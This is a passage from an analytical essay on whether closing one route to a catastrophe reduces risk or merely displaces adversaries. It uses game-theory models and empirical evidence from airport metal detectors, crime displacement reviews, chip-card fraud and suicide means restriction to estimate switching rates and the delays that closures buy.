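All these costs vary between adversaries. A group of biologists may find the pathogen route cheapest, in which case closing it first would affect them. A group that knows only one route is an extreme case, because it can't switch at all. The cheapest-route model is close to the opposite extreme, since every adversary in it ranks the routes in the same order and switching adds only the difference in cost between routes.

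### Harder cases

An adversary with resources of 100 doesn't have to choose among the four routes, since together they cost 18. It would have no reason to try more than one if each were certain to work. But suppose the routes succeed independently, with the low chances used earlier, and the adversary tries every open route. Closing the software route then lowers the risk from 0.228 to 0.143, as before. So when routes are unreliable, closing one can help even against a very rich adversary, provided the adversary can't use the money it saves to try the open routes again.

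Whether attackers spread their efforts depends partly on how much luck affects who wins each target. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) studies a game in which attacker and defender divide their forces without seeing each other's choices. In one version, the attacker needs to win only one of several targets, and whoever commits more force to a target is certain to win it. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random. A second attack would use up resources when one success is enough, and the random choice keeps the defender from knowing which target to concentrate on.

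Kovenock and Roberson contrast this with earlier work by Clark and Konrad, in which the side with more force is more likely to win but not certain to. In that version, the attacker's best strategy is to strike every target. In an experiment on both versions, people playing the attacker struck a single random target more than 80% of the time when force alone decided the outcome. When luck mattered too, they still did so almost 45% of the time and struck every target less than 30% of the time. It is mildly reassuring that players often failed to spread their attacks when they should have, but a state planning for years would probably think harder than someone in a laboratory game.

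An adversary may also not know which routes are closed. If the government closes the software route secretly, every adversary still tries it first. Each one spends 1 before discovering that it doesn't work, then needs another 3 for the pathogen. Only those who started with at least 4 have enough for both, so the share of adversaries still capable of causing a catastrophe falls to 25%, compared with 33% if the closure is public. If half of those who try the software route are also caught, the share falls to 12.5%. Secretly closing the pathogen route would achieve nothing while the software route stayed open, because nobody would try the pathogen.

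Protecting a weak site can draw attention to it. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a defender who knows which sites are weak when the attacker doesn't. As Kovenock and Roberson explain, such a defender wants to protect its weakest sites without revealing which ones they are. Adversaries who see the electricity network being hardened could likewise infer that it had been easy to attack, and that an unhardened water network may still be.

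Other adversaries have an aim that only one route serves. Suppose some hostile states would attack only if they could deny responsibility, and they believe that only a software break-in allows this. Closing that route stops them, however rich they are. If they make up a fifth of adversaries at every level of resources, closing the software route leaves 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%, of adversaries able and willing to cause the catastrophe. A planner who considers only adversaries' resources would overlook this benefit.

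### Attackers and defenders in game theory

Game theorists have worked out how to defend against an attacker who responds to the defences. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) represents a computer system as a network of places joined by passages. The attacker starts outside and moves towards whatever it finds valuable. The defender can spend a fixed budget on making any of the passages harder to get through, but can never block one completely.

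They compare this to building walls across hallways, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. Suppose every path to a single prize passes through one of three hallways, with widths 1, 2 and 3. The defender has 12 bricks, and the attacker will climb the lowest wall. The best defence uses 2, 4 and 6 bricks, which makes every wall 2 high. Any other arrangement leaves at least one wall lower than 2, because raising one wall takes bricks from another.

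This is a perimeter defence. The three hallways are a blocking set, because every path to the prize crosses at least one of them. When there are several blocking sets, the defender should choose the one with the smallest total width. Network firewalls work the same way, since an organisation's boundary with the internet is usually much narrower than everything inside it.

Defence in depth becomes the best strategy when the attacker also gains from intermediate steps. In another example from Barth and colleagues, an attacker gains something by breaking into a company's web server and more by going on to its database. If the company defends only the database, the attacker takes the web server at no cost. If it defends only the web server, an attacker who gets through gains five times what the attack cost. Dividing the budget equally between the two limits the attacker's gain to no more than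 the cost of the attack.

A catastrophe that several routes can cause is more like the single prize, so a perimeter is the better defence under this model. But the model doesn't account for defences failing unexpectedly, which is a good reason to keep a second barrier even when the adversary would gain nothing by getting past only the first.

Barth and colleagues' main result is that a defender who starts with no knowledge of the system, and gradually moves money to the passages that attackers use, eventually does almost as well as one who planned the best fixed defence in advance. The attackers' choices reveal which paths they find cheap or profitable. Barth and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for catastrophes, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned. The invented government can learn something from failed plots and smaller attacks, but it can't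 wait to see which route causes the catastrophe.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants. The attacker sees the defences and picks the target with the highest expected value, which is its chance of success multiplied by the value it places on success. Defending one target makes an attack on the others more likely, so the defender sometimes does better by leaving a target more vulnerable, even if protecting it would cost nothing.

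Closing one route can raise the risk if the adversary switches to another that is more likely to succeed. Suppose a state values a catastrophe caused through software three times as much as one caused by a pathogen, because it could deny responsibility for the software attack. Its software attack has a 0.10 chance of success and its pathogen attack a 0.20 chance. It compares 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 with 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 and chooses software, so the risk is 0.10. If the defending government closes the software route, the state switches to the pathogen and the risk doubles to 0.20. If the government instead lowers the software attack's chance of success to 0.07, the state compares 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 with 0.20 and stays with software, so the risk falls to 0.07.

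This example shows that closing a route can increase the risk, but it would be reckless to leave one open because of such a calculation. The government would have to know the state's preferences very precisely, and other adversaries could use the open route too. The example is still a reason to check whether adversaries would switch to a more dangerous route than the one they use now.

Bier's summary applies the model to American policy. If builders had a technology that made buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable, and attackers simply moved to those with 99, the owners of the tallest buildings would benefit and everyone else would gain very little. Inspecting containers at the ports that ship 80% of them may achieve nothing if smugglers can use the ports that ship the other 20%. Bier also warns against leaving such decisions to separate owners, because each gains by sending attackers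 elsewhere and together they spend more on security than is best for society. A government department responsible only for software has a similar incentive, because it can report success when attacks on software stop, even if the attackers have moved to a route that another department is responsible for.

The model also suggests that when there are very many equally attractive targets, protecting them isn't worth the cost because each is so unlikely to be attacked. Bier concludes that the defender should then try to make attacking less worthwhile in general, such as through intelligence work that interrupts plots early. For a catastrophe, the loss may be large enough to justify closing the routes if there are a dozen, but probably not if planners keep finding thousands.

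Robert Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) shows that when a defender must commit first and the attacker then chooses where to strike, the defender should make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible, even if the two value the targets differently. When every route leads to the same catastrophe and the routes differ only in difficulty, this means making the easiest open route harder.

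*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) adds two complications that matter for the invented country. Some spending, such as on border defence and intelligence, can protect every site at once, just as blocking a shared step can obstruct several routes. And some threats, such as disease, can come from nature as well as from terrorists. Measures that stop outbreaks could therefore save many lives even if a pathogen is never an adversary's easiest route.

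### New York, Chicago and the same catastrophe

Terrorists who can't attack their preferred target may choose one where they do less damage. To measure how much this helps a defender, *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) defines a system's defensibility as the extra share of its total value that survives an attack because of the defence.

Bier and Gutfraind's main example uses estimates of expected yearly property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas, which total $719 million. New York accounts for $413 million and Chicago for $115 million. They treat each area as a single target that one attack destroys completely, unless the defender has protected it perfectly. With no defences, the attacker strikes New York, and 42.6% of the total value survives. If the defender protects New York, the attacker strikes Chicago instead, and 84% survives.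 Protecting New York raises the surviving share by about 41 percentage points, even though the attacker still destroys Chicago.

Defensibility is much lower when the second most valuable target is worth nearly as much as the first. Bier and Gutfraind average defensibility over defences that protect from one to all ten targets. The average is 53% for city property but only 11% for the main airports in the same areas, valued by number of departures. They also invent a set of ten targets worth from 719 down to 413. Protecting the most valuable one lowers the damage only to 712, the value of the second, and the set's average defensibility is 2.5%.

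They also model an attacker who picks targets at random, regardless of the defences. For the nearly equal targets, average defensibility rises from 2.5% to 5.9%, because a random attacker sometimes wastes an attack on a protected target. For city property it falls from 53% to less than 9%, because a random attacker often strikes places that were hardly worth protecting. So whether an intelligent attacker is harder to defend against than a random one depends on how much worse its second-choice target is than its first.

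If *v*₁ is the damage from an adversary's best target and *v*₂ the damage from the next best, protecting the best one reduces the damage by *v*₁ − *v*₂. An adversary pushed from New York to Chicago, for example, destroys $115 million of property instead of $413 million. When every route leads to the same catastrophe, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are equal, so the damage doesn't fall until the defender has closed every route. In the invented country, an adversary who switches from software to a pathogen still kills a large part of the population.

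Closing some routes can still reduce risk because the remaining routes may be harder for an adversary to use. In Bier and Gutfraind's example, all targets are equally easy to attack but the damage varies. In the cheapest-route model, the difficulty varies but the damage is always the same, so closing a route reduces risk only if some adversaries can't or won't take a harder one, or are less likely to succeed if they do. Evidence that terrorists moved to less damaging targets after a defence improved is therefore encouraging about terrorism in general but is of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe.

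### Choosing what to close

The cheapest-route model implies that defenders should first raise the cost of the cheapest open route until it matches the next cheapest, then raise the cost of both together until they match the third, and so on.

Suppose the invented government has 5 units to spend, and each unit raises the cost of one route by 1. It should first spend 2 on software, raising that cost from 1 to 3, the same as the pathogen. It should then spend 1 on each, so that both cost 4, the same as recruiting people. Dividing the last unit equally among the three listed routes raises each cost to about 4.33, and the share of adversaries able to pay falls to 23%. Spending all 5 units on software would raise its cost to 6, but adversaries could still use a pathogen for 3, so 33% could pay.

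The returns fall quickly. The first 2 units stop two thirds of adversaries, the next 2 stop about 8%, and the last stops about 2%. Each step has to cover more routes to raise the lowest cost by the same amount, and fewer adversaries are left to stop.

Nuclear security engineers call the result balanced protection. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says an adversary should meet comparably effective measures however it tries to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. Wyss quotes a colloquial version in *Quantifying the Degree of Balance in Physical Protection Systems*, that a facility shouldn't have "tightly locked doors and wide-open windows".

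Wyss measures protection on a path by the chance that guards stop an attack, which is the chance that they interrupt it in time multiplied by the chance that they then defeat the attackers. If these chances are 0.9 and 0.8, the guards stop 72% of attacks on that path. Wyss thinks it reasonable to rate the whole facility by its weakest path, because an intelligent adversary will look for it. Averaging across paths can overstate protection. If guards would stop 90% of attacks on each of five paths but only 30% on a sixth, the average is 80%, but an adversary who knows the facility will take the sixth path and succeed 70% of the time.

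When defences are balanced across routes, a perfect proof from verified hardening may be more than the government needs. Once breaking into the control systems costs more than making a pathogen, strengthening the control systems further stops no more adversaries until the pathogen route also becomes harder. If ordinary security could raise the cost of a break-in from 1 to 3, it would stop as many adversaries as a proof that made break-ins impossible. The proof becomes more valuable if the government plans to make the other routes harder, or if ordinary security would weaken as attackers improved.

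Protecting all routes equally is a poor goal when one is much more expensive to protect. If raising the adversary's cost for the pathogen route by 1 took 100 units of spending, the government might do better to stop once the software route cost the adversary 3. Equal protection also doesn't require equal spending. Recruiting people costs the adversary 4 before the government spends anything, so the government can wait to spend on that route until the others cost 4 too.

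The most serious objection is that nobody knows these costs. Planners can't look up the price of an engineered pathogen, and the people who know most about it have good reasons not to publish it. Mistaken guesses about what adversaries want can also make a defence useless. In one of Bier and Gutfraind's examples, the defender protects Chicago's airport because it is the busiest, but the attacker chooses by city size and strikes Los Angeles, so protecting the first airport makes no difference.

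Barth and colleagues show how much an attacker can gain when the defender doesn't know what to protect. If only one of several equally accessible places holds a prize, and the defender doesn't know which, it can only spread its budget equally among them. With ten places, the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the defender knew where the prize was.

However, choosing well doesn't always require exact costs. Suppose the planners think there is a 70% chance that software costs 1 and a 30% chance that it costs 5, and are confident about the other costs. Before any closure, the expected share of capable adversaries is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 80%. Closing the software route lowers it to 33% whichever cost is right. Closing the pathogen route instead lowers it only to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 77.5%. The government should start with software, even though it may be wrong about which route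 is cheapest.

When the planners are uncertain about costs, closing the pathogen route has a small value instead of none, so they have a reason to spread protection somewhat more widely than the simple rule suggests. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) assigns probabilities to both the attacker's resources and its preferences, which is more realistic than assuming known costs. Intelligence about either is valuable because it could keep the government from strengthening a route that nobody would use. Rough expert ratings can also help, as in the tool that Canavese and colleagues describe, but experts can't rate a route they have never thought of.

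The cost of the unlisted route limits how many adversaries planners can stop by closing the other routes. In the invented country that cost was 10, so closing the three listed routes stopped 90% of adversaries. If it were 2, closing the software route would stop half of them, and closing the pathogen and people routes as well would stop nobody else.

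## How often people switched when one route was closed

In the invented country, closing the software route stopped two thirds of adversaries, but that result depended on an assumption about how resources were spread among them. Nobody has records of such catastrophes to check the assumption against. There are records of what happened when governments and companies closed one route to hijacking, ordinary crime, card fraud or suicide. In all four cases, some people switched to another route and others gave up, but the proportions varied widely.

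### Metal detectors in airports

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 39 flights from American airports in 1969, and 64 flights from airports elsewhere in 1970. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and airports in other countries gradually followed. Hijackers made only two attempts on flights from American airports in 1973, as Dugan, LaFree and Piquero report in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005).

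Some terrorists seem to have switched from hijacking to other ways of taking hostages. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled the number of each kind of attack using past numbers of every kind, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, sieges fell and, in the long run, assassinations rose.

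Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) examine the same episode with a longer series in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*. In the three years after January 1973, hijackings dropped steeply while other hostage-taking rose greatly. They find this unsurprising, because a kidnapping can also bring a ransom, prisoner releases and wide publicity. Kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so the terrorists who switched may have done more harm than before. Similarly, the embassy walls reduced attacks on embassy grounds but increased attacks on diplomats outside them.

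Enders and Sandler found that attacks on diplomats decreased along with hijackings after airports installed metal detectors, so closing a route can sometimes reduce attacks that don't use it.

Between 1978 and 1981, other hijackers got past the metal detectors. Some carried plastic guns, and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. They had reopened the old route rather than switched to a new one. Metal detectors do nothing about weapons that aren't metal, a weakness they share with proofs whose specifications are incomplete.

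Dugan and her colleagues studied only hijackings, including many unrelated to terrorism. They used 826 attempts worldwide up to 1985 to estimate how the rate of new attempts changed after early 1973. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Hijacking attempts | Number | Change in rate after early 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From American airports | 265 | −80% |
| From other airports | 556 | −48% |
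| Not by terrorists | 700 | −63% |
| By terrorists | 123 | −47% |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the new measures reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. With only 123 terrorist attempts, the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%, so the measures may have discouraged terrorists as much as everyone else. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups.

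The fall at other airports is some evidence that hijackers didn't simply move abroad, although many of those airports were installing detectors too.

The figures also can't isolate the effect of the detectors, because within five weeks of installing them the United States stationed police at airport checkpoints and signed an agreement with Cuba to return hijackers or put them on trial. Another result suggests that the estimated effect of a policy sometimes includes changes the policy didn't cause. After American regulators ordered tighter screening at American airports only, in January 1972, hijackings fell at airports in the rest of the world but not in the United States.

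An earlier study by Landes, which Dugan and colleagues describe, estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 without the 1973 measures. Only 11 took place in that period. But hijackers copied one another. Holden calculated that each successful American hijacking for ransom led to an average of two more attempts. If so, stopping one success could prevent several attempts. Copying also means that a forecast based on the peak of a craze may be too high, because the craze might have faded anyway.

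None of these studies followed individual hijackers, so nobody knows what proportion took up kidnapping. Many probably had no reason to. About a third of the attempts in the data involved a diversion to Cuba, often because the hijacker wanted to go there, and kidnapping someone on the ground would not have achieved that. When Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the rate of these attempts fell by about a third, even though the planes were no harder to seize.

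### Burglary, robbery and other ordinary crime

Criminologists call switching "displacement". They also look for the opposite, where crime also falls at unprotected targets, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection ends. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by improving locks or lighting. The evaluations included 574 checks for these effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and the opposite effect in 27%.

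Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crimes a project prevented with any increase nearby. When crime moved to neighbouring areas, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the project area.

These averages are encouraging, but they combine several kinds of switching. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks 572 checks down by type.

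| What the offender might change | Checks | Displacement | Spread of benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The benefit spread more often than crime moved in checks of neighbouring places, but not in the other 300 checks combined, where crime moved in 28% and the benefit spread in 17%. An adversary who switches from hacking to making a pathogen is changing method, and the review has only 49 checks for that kind of change.

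The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or a spread of the benefit. A tiny increase next door and a complete relocation would each count as one case of displacement. Displacement is also easy to miss, because a burglar may move to a district whose police don't share their data, or take up internet fraud, which is harder to detect.

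Later reviews mostly agree that targeting crime in one place rarely pushes much of it into neighbouring places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of larger areas, where a short move would still show up in the figures, and reports that displacement was uncommon. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 systematic reviews and concludes that projects aimed at particular places don't substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

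*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by the British security research centre CREST, reports that 38 of the 69 studies that looked for displacement (55%) found some. Much of the gap between this figure and Guerette and Bowers's 26% may come from counting studies rather than individual checks. The studies Guerette and Bowers reviewed made between five and six checks each on average, and a study that looks for displacement in several ways has several chances to find it. Of the 33 studies in the CREST review that looked for a spread of the benefit, 30 found it, though researchers may be more likely to look for one when they already suspect it.

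CREST's reviewers found very few cases of the kinds of switching that matter most here. Of the 38 studies, 28 found that crime had moved to another place, but only two found that burglars changed their methods after protection improved, and one found that pirates changed their tactics. The reviewers call this an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, where the choice of target and method matters a great deal.

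One of the cases closely resembles a switch between two routes in the invented country. After the port of Rotterdam improved its security, port employees began helping organised criminals traffic cocaine by bypassing checks or supplying information and access cards. Better barriers made people with valid access more useful to the smugglers, just as verified hardening of the control systems would make power station staff more useful to a saboteur.

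In other cases, offenders seem to have stopped. When banks in New York and Los Angeles made cash machines safer in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that robbers had moved to banks or other targets. After the police and local authorities disrupted street prostitution in one part of London, many of the women gave it up. They told researchers they had worked as prostitutes only because it was an easy way to make money.

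### Chip cards and online fraud

The information on a payment card's magnetic stripe doesn't change, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copying it almost useless. But the chip doesn't protect online payments, where the shop never sees the card.

In many countries, online fraud rates rose significantly soon after banks began issuing chip cards in the 2000s. Fumiko Hayashi, a payments researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, attributes the rise to fraudsters changing targets. Some of these countries later reduced online fraud by checking customers' identities more strictly and monitoring payments as they happened.

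The United States began switching to chip cards much later, in 2015, and Hayashi looked for the same pattern in its debit card data but didn't find it. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, online fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chip cards could have had much effect. It then rose by less than 2 cents by 2017 and by slightly more than 2 cents in the following two years. On the smaller networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, the rate quadrupled from 2.1 to 8.5 cents between 2013 and 2015, rose by less than 3 cents in the next two years, and then fell.

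Many American fraudsters didn't need to give up or switch, because the old route was still open. American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, and a terminal that couldn't read the chip would often accept the stripe. Cards on the larger networks also didn't need a PIN, so a thief could use a stolen card. The table shows losses to in-person debit card fraud per $100 spent in person, using figures from two of Hayashi's briefings for the Kansas City Fed.

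| Type of in-person fraud | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit cards, larger networks | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents | 8.0 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, larger networks | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents | 2.2 cents |

On the larger networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents per $100 in 2017 but was back to its old level by 2021, and fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled. In Australia and France, where chip cards normally need a PIN, counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. So fraud moved online in the countries that closed the in-person route, but moved little at first in the country that left it partly open.

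Hayashi gives another reason for the difference. Americans were already buying a lot online by 2015, so card companies and shops had adopted fairly advanced defences against online fraud. Other countries had much less online spending to protect in the 2000s. Online fraud was therefore harder in the United States when fraudsters might have switched to it.

Online fraud has since become more common in the United States. Hayashi's February 2026 update for the Kansas City Fed reports that the rate on the PIN networks rose by more than 10 cents per $100 between 2021 and 2023 and overtook the rate on the larger networks. The PIN networks handled only 5% of online debit card spending in 2023. Rates on both kinds of network were higher than Australia's 19.2 cents and the European Economic Area's 10.3 cents. An industry survey reports a larger rise, from 26.1 cents in 2019 to 41.6 cents in 2023, but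 it weights all participating banks equally, so small banks strongly influence the result.

These increases came long after 2015, and chip cards may have had little to do with them. Online debit spending on the larger networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, which gave criminals more to steal online regardless of any change in shops. The data also cover only debit cards from larger banks, and Hayashi had to estimate how much of those banks' spending was in shops and how much was online. None of the briefings compares total fraud with what it would have been without chips, so they don't show how much of the reduction in shop fraud was offset by fraud online.

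In-person fraud in Australia cost 1.0 cents per $100 in 2023, about a nineteenth of the online rate. Once defenders have closed one route thoroughly, most of the remaining losses come through the other.

### Suicide prevention

When Britain replaced its poisonous domestic gas with a non-poisonous kind, the suicide rate in England and Wales fell by about 30%. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) analysed data from 1960 to 1971 and found that gas suicides fell sharply in every age and sex group, in step with the change in the gas. He concluded that this change had likely caused the fall, and that better psychiatric care or voluntary services could not have produced such a pattern. But suicides by other means generally increased, markedly in some groups.

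Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* reports 5,298 suicides in England and Wales in 1958 and 3,944 in 1977. Suicides that didn't involve gas rose from 2,661 to 3,936. That increase of 1,275 offset just under half of the fall in suicides involving gas. This doesn't show that half of the people at risk switched, because the population was also growing and other causes of suicide may have changed over those 19 years.

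In *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, a reanalysis by Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), a rise in suicides by other methods partly offset the gain from restricting one method among women and younger men. There was very little offset among older men, even though they had at least as much access to alternatives. Gunnell and his colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether people find an alternative acceptable, not just on whether they have one.

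Other countries that made the same change had mixed results. In studies reviewed in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), the overall suicide rate fell by 18% in Switzerland but rose by 31% in the Netherlands and 34% in Belgium. According to Lester, Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide was already increasing in the Netherlands and Scotland, and that this hid the benefit. Lester's own analysis found signs of switching in the Netherlands but no clear signs in Scotland.

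Lim and colleagues also compared 29 measures against various poisons in many countries. If people always switched, suicides by other methods should have risen as much as suicides by the targeted poison fell. Lim and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two changes, and concluded that the changes in suicides by other methods were coincidental.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The published equation uses the change in suicides by other methods to predict the fall in suicides by the restricted method, but if people switched, the fall would cause the change in the others. Suicides by other methods also vary for many unrelated reasons, and using such a variable figure as the predictor pushes the estimated relationship towards zero even when some people do switch. The comparison also does not account for trends that began before each measure. The English data are better evidence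 that switching was only partial, because the timing in each group can be compared with the change in the gas.

According to *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), many people who lose access to one method of suicide don't look for another, and those who do tend to use less lethal ones. People who switch are therefore less likely to die, so counting only how many switch would underestimate the number of lives saved.

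### What went with switching

Clarke and Mayhew found the British gas figures encouraging for crime prevention. They reasoned that if removing an opportunity can prevent even suicide, which people usually attribute to strong inner motives, it should also prevent crimes with weaker motives. The argument is persuasive for shoplifting but less so for terrorism, because the motive for suicide may be strong without lasting. Lim and colleagues point out that many suicide attempts are impulsive, so a delay can be enough to save somebody. A terrorist group that has worked towards an attack for years is unlikely to give up because of a month's delay.

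Persistence therefore seems to predict switching better than strength of feeling does. Terrorist groups and professional fraudsters keep trying, and both switched. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing likewise expects career criminals and addicts to look for new opportunities, and casual offenders to stop. Someone who occasionally steals from a local supermarket probably won't travel across town to find one with worse security.

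The card data are the best evidence that easy alternatives matter, because fraudsters everywhere want much the same thing. Fraud moved online where defenders had closed the in-person route and online payments were poorly protected. It mostly stayed in person where that route still worked and online payments were better protected. This fits a model in which people take the easiest route available. But some people don't switch even when an alternative is easy, as the older men in England show.

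The evidence about transferable skills is thinner. Criminologists expect offenders to prefer places and methods they already know, and hijacking and kidnapping both require controlling hostages and negotiating. But none of these studies measured people's skills and compared those who could switch easily with those who couldn't. Skill remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly separated it from persistence, since people who persist have more time to learn.

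How often people switched may depend most on whether another route served the same aim. Terrorists who wanted a ransom or publicity could kidnap people instead of hijacking planes, but hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba couldn't get there by kidnapping. An offender can also give up crime without giving up the aim if there is a lawful way to achieve it. Many crimes bring in money, but so does a job, which may be why some of the women in London found another way to earn a living.

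These explanations overlap too much for us to tell from four cases how much each one matters. Professional fraudsters, for example, are persistent, have useful skills, can choose among several ways to steal, and want something that any of those ways would provide. A researcher would need to find fraudsters who had some of these advantages but not others, and then close the same route to all of them.

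### Adversaries who want a catastrophe

A group that wants to kill a large part of a country's population is more like a terrorist organisation than a shoplifter. It has to keep working for a long time, its aim has no lawful substitute, and any of the four routes in the invented country would achieve it. This suggests more switching than the 26% in the crime review.

However, switching may be less common between routes to catastrophe, because the alternatives can be harder to take up. Someone who can hijack a plane can probably learn to kidnap a diplomat, and someone who steals card numbers can learn to use them online. Hacking and making a pathogen differ more in the skill and equipment they need than the routes in any of the four cases did, so a group that badly wanted to switch might still fail.

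Average switching rates are also a poor guide to how rare adversaries behave. Suppose better locks stop 1,000 thieves, of whom 990 give up and 10 find another way to steal. The overall switching rate is 1%, but if only those 10 would ever have attempted something catastrophic, the rate that matters for catastrophic risk is 100%. Studies of crime mostly count people like the other 990, because they commit most of the offences in the data.

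It helps to separate how many adversaries switch from how well they do afterwards. Let *s* be the share who switch, and let *r* be their chance of success on the new route divided by their chance on the old one. If the software route had a 0.10 chance of causing a catastrophe, and all the chances are fairly small, closing it lowers the total risk by about:

```
0.10 × (1 − s × r)
```

| Share who switch (*s*) | Relative chance of success (*r*) | Fall in risk |
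| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

For suicide, the data suggest that *s* is well below 1 and *r* is also below 1. For persistent adversaries who seek a catastrophe, it would be safer to assume that *s* is close to 1. The benefit of closing a route then depends mostly on *r*, and so on how difficult the remaining routes are. That difficulty depends on biology or the loyalty of power station staff, so it can't be estimated from burglary statistics.

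A low number of attempts can also be falsely reassuring when one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Dugan and colleagues' data show no hijackings of flights from American airports from 1992 until a failed attempt in 2000. The next incident was on 11 September 2001, when terrorists seized four planes and killed almost 3,000 people. Before then, anyone who judged airport security by the number of hijackings would have thought the route was almost closed, as it probably was for most hijackers.

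## When closing some routes buys time, warning or deterrence

A persistent adversary who loses one route will probably look for another. Closing the first route can still help the defender if the adversary needs years to raise the money for the next one, if the police are likely to notice somebody preparing it, or if the next route is so unlikely to work that the adversary decides not to try.

### How long a closure delays an adversary

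In the cheapest-route model, closing the invented country's software route raised the cost of the cheapest open route from 1 to 3. The model kept each adversary's resources fixed, but real groups recruit members, raise money and get better tools, so a group that lacks the resources for a pathogen today may have them in a few years.

Let an adversary's resources grow by a factor *g* each year. If it starts with *R*, it has R × gᵗ after *t* years, and it can afford a route that costs *c* after log(c/R) / log(g) years. If the cheapest cost rises from c₁ to c₂, the starting amount cancels out:

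```
delay in years = log(c₂ / c₁) / log(g)
```

| Routes closed | Cheapest open cost | Delay if resources grow 10% a year | Delay if they double | Delay if they grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 3 | 11.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |
| Software and pathogen | 4 | 14.5 years | 2.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Software, pathogen and people | 10 | 24.2 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |

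These are the longest possible delays, because they apply to an adversary with just enough resources for the software route. If resources double yearly, a group that starts with 2 waits only 0.6 years, and a group that starts with 3 doesn't wait at all. With the software route closed, a third of the country's adversaries are still capable immediately. If they all double their resources every year, two thirds are capable after one year and all of them after 1.6 years.

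The delay depends on how many times more the cheapest open route costs after the closures. If an adversary's resources double every year, raising the lowest cost from 1 to 3 units delays the adversary by 1.6 years, but the same 2-unit increase from 10 to 12 causes a delay of about three months.

A defender can lengthen the delay by continuing to make the open routes harder to use. If the cost of using them rises by half every year while the adversary's resources double, the delay grows from 1.6 years to 3.8. If the cost also doubles every year, the adversary never catches up. But if new technology halves the cost of a pathogen every year, the delay shrinks to 0.8 years.

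### What has to happen before the delay ends

If nothing else changes, the catastrophe comes 1.6 years later. People would get to live those extra years, which is worth a good deal, but the risk over a century would hardly change. To prevent the catastrophe, somebody has to use the delay to deal with the routes still open, for instance by developing a way to detect any new pathogen and stop it spreading.

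Suppose such a lasting fix arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years. The chance that it arrives within a delay of *D* years is then 1 − e^(−0.2D). That chance is 9% for a delay of half a year, 27% for 1.6 years, and 49% for the 3.3 years gained by closing all three routes.

The delay adds the full 27 percentage points only if the adversary would otherwise have struck immediately. If capable adversaries instead strike at a rate of 0.3 a year, the fix has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40% chance of arriving first even without a closure. With the 1.6-year delay, the chance is 56%. The closure then adds only 16 percentage points, because the country would have had some of that time anyway.

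The closure can also delay the fix. If the government becomes complacent after hardening its software and halves its work on pathogens, the rate at which the fix arrives might fall to 0.1 a year. The chance of having it within 1.6 years would then be 15%.

### Alarms, barriers and guards

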